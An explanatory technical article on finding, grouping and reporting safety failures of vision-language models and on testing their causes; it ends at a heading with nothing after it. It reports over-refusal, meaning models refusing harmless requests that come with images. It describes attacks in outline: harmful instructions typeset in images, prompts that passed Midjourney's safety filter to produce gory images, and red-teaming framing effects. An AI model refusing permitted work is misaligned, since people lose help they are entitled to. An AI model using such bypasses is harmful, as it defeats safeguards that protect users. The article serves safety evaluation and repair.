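# Using failure-mode reports to guide safety repairs of multimodal models

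## Multimodal models, their safety failures and how they are trained

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, here mostly images and text. These models fail more often under certain conditions, such as when a harmful instruction appears inside a picture or when a pedestrian is half hidden at night. A failure mode is a describable set of conditions under which a model fails much more often than it does overall. Safety repair guided by failure-mode reports means writing these modes down, choosing a remedy for each and retesting the repaired model.

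A request can be unsafe even when its text and image are each harmless. In an example from *Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a user asks an assistant how to practise running and attaches a photograph of the spot. The assistant can simply answer if the photograph shows a clean walkway, but at the edge of a cliff the same answer is dangerous, and the assistant should warn the user first. Checking the text and image separately does little to catch such requests. The input filters of GPT-4V and Gemini passed about 95% of the items as safe in the test set of such pairs from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024).

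### How a vision-language model is built

A vision-language model (VLM) is a multimodal model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. It has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. A connecting layer converts these vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model, usually by far the largest part, takes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends this design to output actions, such as a planned driving path.

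The connecting layer can be very small. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an image encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a connecting layer of 50 million. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, the combined model answered 56.8% correctly, compared with 42.3% without the pictures. This result concerns accuracy and has no direct bearing on refusals, but it shows how much of a VLM can be an unaltered text model.

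Most developers train the connecting layer first, largely on images with captions, and then adjust more of the model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this two-stage order for LLaVA, a widely used open VLM. For the more recent Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) trained the connecting layer alone on about 67 billion tokens and then all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning.

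### Why safety training in text may not reach images

The language model's developer has usually already trained it, on written examples, to decline harmful requests, such as those for weapons instructions. In older VLMs, this training largely failed to carry over to pictures with the same content, even though the connecting layer is meant to put pictures and words into a common form. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave three of these models harmful images and, separately, captions with the same content. Qwen-VL-Chat withheld a harmful response for 88.7% of the captions about knives but only 5.4% of the pictures. The other two models withheld a harmful response for almost none of the pictures.

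One explanation is that visual training without safety examples makes the language model forget what it had learned about safety. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) argue this in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, adding that the model forgets more when training changes more of its parameters. The results of Xu and colleagues are evidence against forgetting as the main cause, at least in their three models, because the VLMs handled harmful text almost exactly as well as the language models inside them (88.7% against 89.0% in the knife case). Xu and colleagues argue instead that image vectors reach the layers where refusal begins in a form that does not trigger it.

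Measurements in other models fit that account. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues found that the average image token enters the network almost unrelated in direction to the average text token (a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 means the same direction). The two become close only deep in the network (0.91 by layer 77). In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), Yang, Stice and colleagues found that models with a wider gap between image and text vectors tended to give more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. That correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only a handful of models. But they then trained models with an added penalty on the gap, and the unsafe rate fell by up to 16.3%, which is better evidence that the gap contributes to unsafe answers. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language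 Models* (2024) reports a much larger drop. Adjusting LLaVA-7B's internal vectors while it ran, with no retraining, cut its unsafe rate from 61.53% to as low as 3.15%, so the model had evidently kept its ability to refuse.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten of them in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026). When the written question was harmful, half the models refused more than 90% of the time, whatever picture came with it. When the question was neutral and only the photograph carried the harmful content, refusals ranged from 10% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% in Qwen3.5-9B. Both models are natively multimodal, so that alone is a poor guide to how a model will treat a harmful photograph. Harmful wording printed inside the image drew refusals of 62% to 100%, probably because the models read the words and treat them like any other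 text. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests that models readily refuse when written as text, so the rates for vaguer requests may well be lower.

As one would expect from this, more safety training in text does little when the danger is in what the picture shows. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5-13B a further round of such training. The success rate of harmful instructions typeset as an image fell from 50% to 3.6%, but the share of proper responses to scenes like the cliff edge rose only from 2.7% to 3.3%.

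### Four kinds of safety failure

Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have declined, often because part of the request is in the image. In an example from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, the user sends a photograph taken looking down from a rooftop and asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together, the image and text suggest that the user is thinking of suicide, and a cheerful reply could do serious harm.

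Over-refusal, the opposite mistake, is when a model refuses a harmless request. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes a case in which GPT-4.1 misread an instruction inside an image and refused to describe the image at all. Images seem to make over-refusal more likely. When Li and colleagues paired a harmful photograph with an unrelated, innocent question, the ten models they tested refused between 3.5% and 42% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for innocent questions with no image.

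The cliff edge is an example of a missed hazard. The user means no harm and the request would be fine in most places, but the model fails to notice or mention what the photograph shows. In an unsafe action, the model creates the danger itself by planning or taking a step, as when a household robot starts a microwave with a knife inside or a VLA plots a driving path through an occupied crossing. All eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024, now long out of date, did worse on unsafe household tasks than in unsafe chat situations. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 13.4% on the household tasks and 43.5% in chat.

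The boundaries between these kinds of failure are not sharp. A cheerful reply to the rooftop photograph could count as harmful compliance or as a missed hazard, depending on how one reads the user's intention, so whoever sorts the failures has to choose a rule and apply it consistently.

A VLM that counts four chairs when there are five has made an accuracy error rather than a safety error, because the mistake harms no one. Much of the evidence on repair concerns tasks like counting, but it still bears on safety. A model cannot warn about a cliff edge that it mistook for a path, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor household results partly to imprecise visual understanding. The engineering is also much the same for both kinds of error. For example, *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often did worse on a problem when it was presented as an image of text. It attributed this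 to the models skipping their step-by-step working, and training them on their own written working, paired with the image, narrowed the gap. Such accuracy results cannot predict how refusals will shift. Unlike a count, which has one right answer, refusals can be too frequent or too rare, and reducing one of those errors may increase the other.

### The training methods that repairs use

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that come with a reference answer. For each image and question, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the reference answer more probable. Training minimises the loss, −log P(answer | image, question), which is zero when the model assigns the answer a probability of 1 and grows as the answer becomes less likely. In targeted fine-tuning, engineers choose or make the examples to correct a particular failure mode. The model learns to imitate the reference answers,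 so the results depend heavily on them. If every unsafe example ends in the same apology, the model may learn to apologise whenever the input includes an image. The presence of an image is then a shortcut, a superficial feature that the model relies on instead of what matters.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, trains the model directly on the pairs and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep it from drifting too far. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the VLM to score well with it. Pairs suit safety work because the worse answer can be the exact mistake developers want to fix, such as running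 tips that ignore the cliff, paired with a reply that mentions the cliff.

Reinforcement learning needs no reference answer to imitate. The model writes its own answers, and a scoring rule gives each a reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and grades each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lee and colleagues used a variant with eight answers per problem. Suppose two of the eight earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO therefore depends on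 problems that the model only sometimes gets right, and on a reward that a program or another model can compute. Lee and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct final answer and a quarter each for the right format and for showing some reasoning.

Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources that any of these methods needs. A language model stores most of what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. The engineer freezes such a matrix, W, and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) needs 131,072, under 1% as many. Training so few numbers does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, but engineers can remove the adapter to restore the original model if a repair goes wrong. The term "adapter" can be confusing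 because many researchers, including Lee and colleagues, also use it for the connecting layer.

### Measuring a failure and repairing it

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. The two rates are measured on different sets of requests, and both are needed to evaluate a repair. After one form of safety fine-tuning that Ding and colleagues examined, the attack success rate of InternVL2.5-8B on typeset instructions fell from 38.8% to zero, but the model refused 42.5% of harmless requests that came with a harmless picture.

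An attack can fail without the model refusing. On a set of harmful requests spread over two images, also from Ding and colleagues, Phi3.5-Vision answered 26% harmfully, flatly refused 35%, and did neither for the remaining 39% or so.

Someone has to judge each response, usually another model, and the marking rule can change the score. *Think in Safety* (2025) gives the case of a user who gets sound advice about a heavy-duty drill together with a reminder to be careful. The automatic marking on the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues counted such answers as wrong, and human raters had to take over. The test items themselves can be open to dispute. MOSSBench consists of 300 image-text pairs meant to be harmless, yet some of them lie near the boundary of real danger, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025). Comparing one model before and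 after a repair, with the same requests and the same judge, avoids most of these difficulties. The whole repair process then runs as follows:

1. Collect the model's errors and group them into failure modes.
2. Write a failure report on each mode, a structured record of its conditions, frequency and probable cause.
3. Choose a remedy, either further training or a change that leaves the weights alone.
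4. Test the repaired model on that failure mode, on the other modes and on cases that it used to handle correctly.
5. Start again with the errors that remain.

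## How individual errors are grouped into failure modes

A developer can learn little from a single wrong answer, because any model will sometimes fail on an odd picture. The purpose of grouping is to find conditions that many errors share. The errors come either from logs of real use or from tests that engineers generate to provoke them. The result is a list of groups, each with a written description and usually a count or failure rate.

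### Slices and the rule for flagging them

The simplest method works on test cases that already carry labels. Suppose someone has recorded the time of day, the weather and the visibility of any pedestrian for every image in a driving test. A slice is then the set of all cases that match a conjunction of such values, for example "time = night AND pedestrian = partly hidden". Its accuracy is

accuracy(slice) = correct answers in the slice / cases in the slice

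and an engineer flags it as a possible failure mode when

accuracy(slice) ≤ accuracy(all cases) − margin

If the model is right 90% of the time overall and the margin is ten points, the rule flags every slice with accuracy of 80% or lower. It would flag a slice of 40 night images with 28 correct answers (70%).

Small slices cause false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on every slice, its measured accuracy on a slice of ten images will still be 80% or lower about a quarter of the time. With 40 images, the chance is about 4%. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce 760 slices when each slice combines the values of two attributes, so an engineer who checks them all will flag some by chance and should retest those on new images.

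Slicing also requires human labels for both the attributes and the correct answers. Researchers have looked for ways to work without one or the other.

### MultiMon: pairs that a model wrongly treats as the same

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, introduced MultiMon, which needs no right answers. It looks for two inputs that differ in meaning but lead to the same output, since at least one of those outputs must be wrong. The target was the text encoder of CLIP, a model that turns captions into vectors and that many image generators of the time used to read their prompts. These generators turn text into pictures, the reverse of what a VLM does, and most of the errors concern accuracy. MultiMon works in three steps:

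1. It compares every pair of captions in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike, provided that a separate text encoder rates them as different. One such pair is a table with a few cups and a table with many cups.
2. A language model, GPT-4 in the main version, reads the pairs and names the general patterns behind them.
3. GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs for each pattern, and the program counts how many of them CLIP also encodes almost identically.

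GPT-4 identified 14 patterns, including ignoring negation and ignoring words such as "few" and "many". For 12 of the 14, CLIP also failed on at least half of the new pairs. Language models that had to guess CLIP's weaknesses without seeing the collected pairs identified only two of the 14.

Tong and colleagues then checked whether confusion in CLIP led to wrong pictures. Two of them labelled images from four generators without knowing which prompts came from MultiMon. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with about 20% for pairs from a version that started with random captions. They could also steer the search towards a particular use. When they restricted it to captions about driving, it found five patterns, and one driving-related result was a 3D scene with a stop sign in place of a yield sign. In a safety test, they combined negation with changes in time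 to write prompts that passed Midjourney's safety filter and still produced gory images, which took less than ten minutes of human work.

The failures MultiMon finds depend on the captions it searches. Confusion about time appeared in only one of the two caption collections, and confusion about numbers only in the other. A company that built its generator on CLIP could also do little with the list of failures, because repairing CLIP changes the vectors it produces, and most systems that use it would then need retraining.

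### Clustering the failures that robots record

A developer with a robot or a car already in use has a log of real failures but no time to watch them all. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, used two general-purpose models instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the last frames before each failure, described the scene and proposed a reason. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted all the reasons into named groups and assigned each failure to a group, with a separate category for failures that fitted nowhere. Because the grouping changes with the wording of the prompt, Gupta and colleagues ran several prompts and merged the results.

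They tried this on dashcam clips of collisions and near misses from a set of 1,500. The drivers were human, but the clips stood in for failures of self-driving cars. The largest groups were rear-end collisions from following too closely (35%), failures to give way at junctions (25%) and unsafe lane changes (18%). Failures to notice pedestrians or cyclists made up 4%. The groups largely matched a typology of crashes from the US Department of Transportation. BERTopic, a standard tool that groups texts by the similarity of their vectors, did worse on the same written reasons. Two of its groups had "silver" and "white" among their keywords, so it had apparently grouped some crashes by car colour.

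The second test used a robot that steers through offices with a small vision network, not a VLM. Thin objects such as the legs of folding chairs accounted for 40–45% of its collisions, and blank walls and cabinets for 20–25%. These shares are rough, since even the low ends of all the groups' ranges add up to 108%. Gupta and colleagues used these groups to choose where to collect expert demonstrations, then retrained the robot. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, although extra demonstrations from anywhere in the building might have achieved part of that improvement.

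The groups also helped a system that warns of imminent crashes. Given the descriptions, it caught 71.4% of the crashes in held-out dashcam videos, up from 42.8% without them, but false alarms rose from 14.7% to 27.5%.

For someone deciding what to repair, the method's main gap is that it examines only failures. A log of crashes shows what share were rear-end collisions, but not how often following another car ends in a crash, because it leaves out the uneventful trips. The slice rule depends on that second figure. A common kind of crash may simply reflect a common situation. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the model can give a plausible but wrong reason for a failure, and every later step builds on those reasons.

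### REVELIO: searching combinations of concepts

In *Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2026) constructed test scenes instead of waiting for failures. Their system, REVELIO, starts from a list of human-written concepts: 30 for driving, such as "cyclist", "fog" and "distant barrier", and 33 for kitchen hazards. A program turns any compatible combination of concepts into pictures, using a driving simulator for the roads and an image generator for the kitchens. Because the contents of each scene are known, fixed rules can supply the right answer. In driving scenes, the VLM has to choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing.

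The failure rate of a combination C is the share of wrong answers over m pictures that contain it:

f(C) = wrong answers / m

Chaudhary and colleagues used five pictures per combination and counted a combination as a failure mode if the model got at least three wrong (60%). This threshold is fixed, unlike the margin in the slice rule, so the two rules can give different results. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 45% of randomly chosen driving scenes, so the threshold was only 15 percentage points above its average failure rate. Gemini 3 Flash failed on under 10% at its medium thinking level, so the same threshold was about 50 points above its average.

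Thirty concepts allow about a billion combinations, and the budget covered 200. REVELIO spends it in one of two ways. Beam search tests single concepts first, keeps five, adds one more concept to each in every possible way, and repeats. It picks the five one at a time by the score

score(C) = f(C) − λ × (largest overlap with a combination already picked)

where overlap means the number of shared concepts divided by the number of different concepts in the two combinations together. "Cyclist, fog" and "cyclist, distant barrier" share one concept out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. The weight λ sets how strongly the search avoids near-copies. The weakness of beam search is its assumption that bad combinations grow out of bad parts. Concepts can also cancel out: scenes with an obstruction and a traffic cone failed only 5.7% of the time, against the 39.7% that the two concepts' separate rates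 would predict.

The alternative uses half the budget for beam search and the rest for Thompson sampling. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, uses the results so far to predict the failure rate of untested combinations and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round, the program randomly draws one set of failure rates consistent with these predictions and their uncertainty, tests a combination with a high rate in that set, and updates the model. The program therefore sometimes tests combinations whose predicted failure rate is moderate but very uncertain.

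For most of the models, both searches found more failure modes than random testing did. Each figure is the percentage of tested combinations that reached the 60% threshold.

| Model | Driving: random | Driving: beam | Driving: Thompson | Kitchen: random | Kitchen: beam | Kitchen: Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
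| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

These safety failures include both missed hazards and overreactions. Qwen3-VL kept driving towards a dumpster in its lane when the traffic light was green. Gemini did not identify the risk of cuts to a child in a kitchen with open scissors. Sonnet made an emergency stop in fog for a barrier that was still far away, and Haiku reported a shock risk from an outlet with its safety cover on.

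To test whether the failure modes were real, Chaudhary and colleagues took the ten worst combinations for each model and made 20 new pictures of each. Counting Gemini's four thinking levels as separate models, this gave 80 driving and 80 kitchen combinations per search method. With Thompson sampling, 79 of the driving combinations failed on at least 80% of the new pictures, but only 26 of the kitchen combinations did. The driving figure overstates the number of separate problems because many of the modes are nearly identical. For example, the five worst for Gemini at medium thinking all combined distant debris with the same simulated town.

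The kitchen results are much weaker. Sonnet's ten worst combinations from the beam search failed on only 2.2% of the new pictures. Five pictures is a small sample, but luck cannot explain a fall of that size, because a combination with a true failure rate of 2.2% would give three wrong answers out of five only about once in 10,000 tries. The first set of pictures probably had some fault or quirk that the second lacked. Chaudhary and colleagues reviewed 200 kitchen pictures by hand and found 21 wrong answers. Four of these came from badly generated pictures and seven from scenes where the official answer was disputable.

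The search returns a set of conditions under which the model fails, although the abstract of the conference version, *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models* (2026), offers developers "actionable diagnoses". Knowing that a VLM mishandles distant debris in one town helps an engineer make more such scenes for training, but the engineer still has to merge the near-duplicates, retest the kitchen modes and find out why the model fails.

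### Training a questioner to find weaknesses

REVELIO can search only what people have listed. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, removed the list and trained a second VLM to ask questions that the first gets wrong. The questioner sees a photograph and writes questions about it, the target model answers, and a third model judges whether each question was valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns, by GRPO, with the reward

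reward = a × (new meaning + new wording) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

Here V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are fixed weights. The questioner thus gets a reward only for a valid question that the target gets wrong, and a penalty for an invalid one. The score for new meaning is high when the question differs in meaning from those the target already got wrong on the same photograph. The score for new wording is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions with the same opening, so the tenth question that starts with "How many" scores 0.1.

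The novelty scores were necessary because, without them, the questioner raised the target's failure rate to 66.7% by repeating a few templates. With them, the target, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered 47.6% of the valid questions wrongly, compared with 32.2% for an untrained questioner and 39.9% for the best method that did not use reinforcement learning. The questions also became harder, such as one that asked for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign.

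A larger target, Qwen3-VL-8B, failed less often, getting 29.4% of questions wrong, though this rose to 39.0% when a larger questioner wrote the questions. Some weaknesses persisted across the three targets, such as reading signs, where failure rates were 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9%. Failures at spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% in the smallest model to 12.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B. These figures measure only accuracy on everyday photographs, with no harmful requests or hazards to report.

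In the last step, a VLM lists the skills each valid question requires, a clustering tool merges similar skills, and a language model names them. Jain and colleagues count 126 skills and present them as a taxonomy of failures, but these are skills the questions tested, whether or not the target was unusually bad at them. The slice rule would flag few of the skills they highlight. The target failed 51.0% of questions about damaged objects, which the simpler methods had asked rarely or never, against 47.6% of questions overall. Of the nine highlighted skills with a reported rate for this questioner, only "hierarchical reasoning", at 61.2%, would qualify with a margin of ten points.

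A developer therefore receives many hard questions and a rough index to them. Using these to repair the model takes further work, which AuditDM and SafeFix attempt by making new training data from the weaknesses they find.

### Where grouping breaks down

One group can contain failures with different causes. The average question from the trained questioner required 3.3 skills, so one wrong answer counts against about three skills, and the count does not show which one was missing. *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error that ordinary scoring combines: not perceiving an object, not recognising which one it is, and not knowing the fact in question. A model that misstates the height of a tower in a photograph could have failed in any of these ways. If it did not know the height, more photographs of towers would not teach it.

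The same problem appears in driving. When Chaudhary and colleagues asked Gemini directly what was in the scenes, it identified a nearby obstruction 97.6% of the time, yet scenes with one still led to a wrong action in 27.0% of cases. Scenes at a junction had the same failure rate, but Gemini recognised the junction only 20.9% of the time. It recognised distant debris 53.0% of the time, so a group named "distant debris" probably mixes failures to recognise the debris with failures to act correctly on it. Separating the two requires a causal test, which none of the four methods includes in its grouping step.

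Attributes that nobody listed are harder to notice, because they never appear in the results. REVELIO's driving list has six kinds of weather and light, all in the daytime, and no concept for a partly hidden person. As configured, it could not have reported the slice "night, pedestrian partly hidden", however badly a model did there. The effect of an unlisted attribute can also be mistaken for that of a listed one. The simulated town that recurs in Gemini's worst modes was among the five hardest concepts for all six model settings that Chaudhary and colleagues compared. The cause is presumably something about the town's streets or lighting rather than its name, but the list has no entry for it.

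The judging model also makes errors. Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for their final scores. Human raters agreed with 80% of its decisions about valid questions and 75% of its decisions about wrong answers, which Jain and colleagues regard as strong agreement. This may well be enough to rank methods if the judge's mistakes affect all of them alike, but it is weak evidence that any single reported failure is real. A repair that trains the model on the judge's "correct" answers would also teach it some of the judge's mistakes.

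Finally, testers find more of what their instructions point them to. This matters most in red-teaming, where people or models deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran a controlled simulation. They rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A single model then followed each version to attack five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

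A typical change in the kind of harm named changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Neither effect is large. At the overall attack success rate of about 17%, they would raise the rate to roughly 20% and 21%. But because the two effects are similar in size, a list of failure modes may reflect the harms named in the instructions as well as the model itself. How specifically the instructions named the harm also mattered. Against GLM-5.2, instructions that named physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named a specific poison succeeded 5.3% of the time, probably because the specific request triggered a refusal.

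Instructions with worked examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%). This finding is less secure, because Feffer and colleagues did not vary the examples, and the five original texts differ in other ways. All the attacks were in text, and a single model judged them, so the size of the effect for requests with images is unknown. A low count of failures in a category may still mean only that testers were not told to look for them, so a developer who compares the frequencies of two failure modes needs to know what the testers were asked to find.

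## What a failure report must contain, and how it identifies a cause

A group of errors can guide repairs once someone has recorded when the model fails, how often, and probably why. A failure report records this for one failure mode, and each field informs a later decision. The right-hand column below fills in the fields for an invented case in which a VLM that warns drivers of dangers ahead fails on the slice "night, pedestrian partly hidden".

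| Field | Decision it serves | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in words | Which new cases belong to this mode | Night; an object hides part of a pedestrian; the model gives no warning |
| Failure rate, with denominator and interval | Whether the mode is real | 66 of 240 (27.5%; 95% interval 22.2–33.5%) |
| Comparison rate | Whether the model does worse here than elsewhere | 320 of 8,000 overall (4.0%) |
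| Severity | How urgent the repair is | The car could hit someone |
| Exposure in real use | How many failures a repair would prevent | Unknown until someone counts such scenes in driving logs |
| Reproducible examples | Whether an engineer can see the failure again | Images, exact prompts, settings and answers |
| Near misses that succeed | Where the mode ends | The same streets by day; the same pedestrians in full view |
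| Model version | Whether the report still applies | Weights, system prompt and image resolution |
| Probable cause | Which kind of remedy to consider | Worked out at the end of this section |
| Proposed remedy | What to try first, and at what cost | Depends on the cause |
| Acceptance test | When the repair counts as finished | New images of the slice, the near misses and old successes, with pass marks fixed in advance |

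The interval shows how far the rate could be off by chance. The Wilson interval, a common choice for shares, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured failure rate, n the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Seven failures in 24 cases would give nearly the same rate as 66 in 240, but an interval of 15% to 49%. The interval covers only chance, and it assumes that the 240 cases are new ones, not the images that led engineers to the slice.

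The comparison rate in the table includes the slice itself. Outside the slice, the model omits a warning in 254 of 7,760 cases (3.3%), so it fails about eight times as often inside the slice.

Severity and exposure determine the order of repairs. If this slice made up one driving scene in 1,000, the model would omit about 0.28 warnings per 1,000 scenes. A failure mode that looks milder, with a 5% failure rate on one scene in 50, would cause it to omit one warning per 1,000 scenes. Engineers cannot estimate exposure from the test set, because they choose how many night scenes it contains.

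Near misses are cases that differ from the failures in one condition and that the model handles correctly. They help catch bad repairs. A model that learned to warn about every parked car at night would pass a test of only hidden pedestrians but fail on the same cars with nobody behind them.

### Published formats

Most published formats are for outsiders who have found a flaw in someone else's model. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 such systems, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. The shortest form, one of OpenAI's, has 7 fields, and the longest, from the research organisation MITRE, has 53. They also consulted 49 experts and found that people who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted detail. Their own form therefore requires only 6 fields and offers up to 30, depending on the answers to three opening questions: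 whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it (a website, an API or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the 12 forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. Without a version, a report can be impossible to check, because a company can change a model behind an API without users noticing.

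Unlike ordinary software bugs, AI flaws may also appear on one attempt and not on the next, so one example proves little. At the hacker conference DEF CON 32, participants in a red-teaming exercise had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. It is still unknown whether the new form leads to more reports or faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

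The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue run by a US nonprofit, is closer to what a repair team needs, because it separates a general failure (a "vulnerability") from each occurrence of it (a "report"). AVID's documentation page *Base Classes* sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. An issue is based on one or a few samples, an advisory on several incidents, and a measurement on data and a metric. A detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. The invented report would qualify as a detection under the slice rule with a margin of ten points. One early vulnerability, a gender bias, is based on two reports that AVID describes as using different metrics and datasets, which is stronger evidence than either report alone. The original design also allowed for model metadata, measurements and mitigation techniques.

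AVID has since paused adding vulnerabilities, the type of entry that could hold failure modes. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so all 277 entries in the rebuilt database's first release are reports.

A developer who starts from a public report will usually have to add the exposure, the near misses and the cause. Outsiders can rarely provide these because finding them requires usage logs, many test runs or access to the model's internals.

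### Five ways to test a cause

To warn about a half-hidden pedestrian, a VLM has to pick up the person from the image, connect this with the driver's question and produce the warning. Five tests help engineers find the step that failed:

1. Replace the image with an accurate description. If the model now gives the warning, it knows what to do with the facts, and the fault lies in getting them from the picture or using them in that form. If it still fails, better vision is unlikely to help. Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared harmful pictures with captions of the same content.
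2. Remove the image. If the answers stay the same, the picture had no influence on them.
3. Change one visual element, for example by erasing the pedestrian and leaving the street as it was. The answer should change only if that element matters to the question.
4. Ask the model to name what it sees, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with Gemini.
5. Probe the internal layers. A simple classifier tries to read the fact from the vectors inside the model, which requires access to the weights.

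Each test can be misleading. A description may reveal the answer by mentioning only what matters, and a direct question may prompt the model to report something it would have missed while giving driving advice. Agreement between several tests is therefore stronger evidence than a clear result from one.

### Do driving models use the image?

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) applied the second and third tests to six small open VLMs from 2024 and 2025. It used 520 road images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, mostly about what a driver should do, such as whether to turn on the headlights. A program derived the correct answers from the images' existing labels. The study measured accuracy on questions about hazards and driving decisions and included no harmful requests.

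When Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one, the models often still gave confident driving advice. A yes-or-no prompt leaves little room for anything else, but the same thing happened when the prompt also asked for an explanation. The models sometimes refused because there was no image, and sometimes recommended an action without any basis. A good score without the image can also mean that the answers are easy to guess, since slowing down is usually the right advice in a question about danger.

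Even with the image, overall accuracy didn't show which kind of errors a model made. PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B both scored 66.7% on questions about bad weather. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes (67.8%) or no (65.8%). SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right but only 43.8% of the "yes" questions, because it tended to say no whatever the picture showed. On a question such as "Is there a hazard?", that bias leads to missed warnings. Moondream 2B tended to say yes instead, and scored 36.6% on clear daytime scenes, where the precautions it recommended were often unnecessary.

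To test a single visual change, Gangisetty and colleagues turned each of 24 clear scenes into versions with fog, rain and snow. The models changed their answers in between 13.4% (Moondream) and 39.3% (PaliGemma) of the pairs. Gangisetty and colleagues take the low figures as evidence of weak grounding in the image. That is probably right for Moondream, but the score counts every change, correct or not, and some questions have the same right answer in fog as in sunshine. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was less accurate than three of the other models.

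A fault in reading the question can also look like a fault in vision. The models gave consistent answers to 78.5–87.1% of reworded weather questions, but when a "not" reversed the meaning, five of the six scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scored 73.4%, but only 56.8% on a second set of questions about junctions. If a report of "missed pedestrians" came from negated questions, engineers would therefore look for the fault in the wrong part of the model.

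### Information that is lost and information that goes unused

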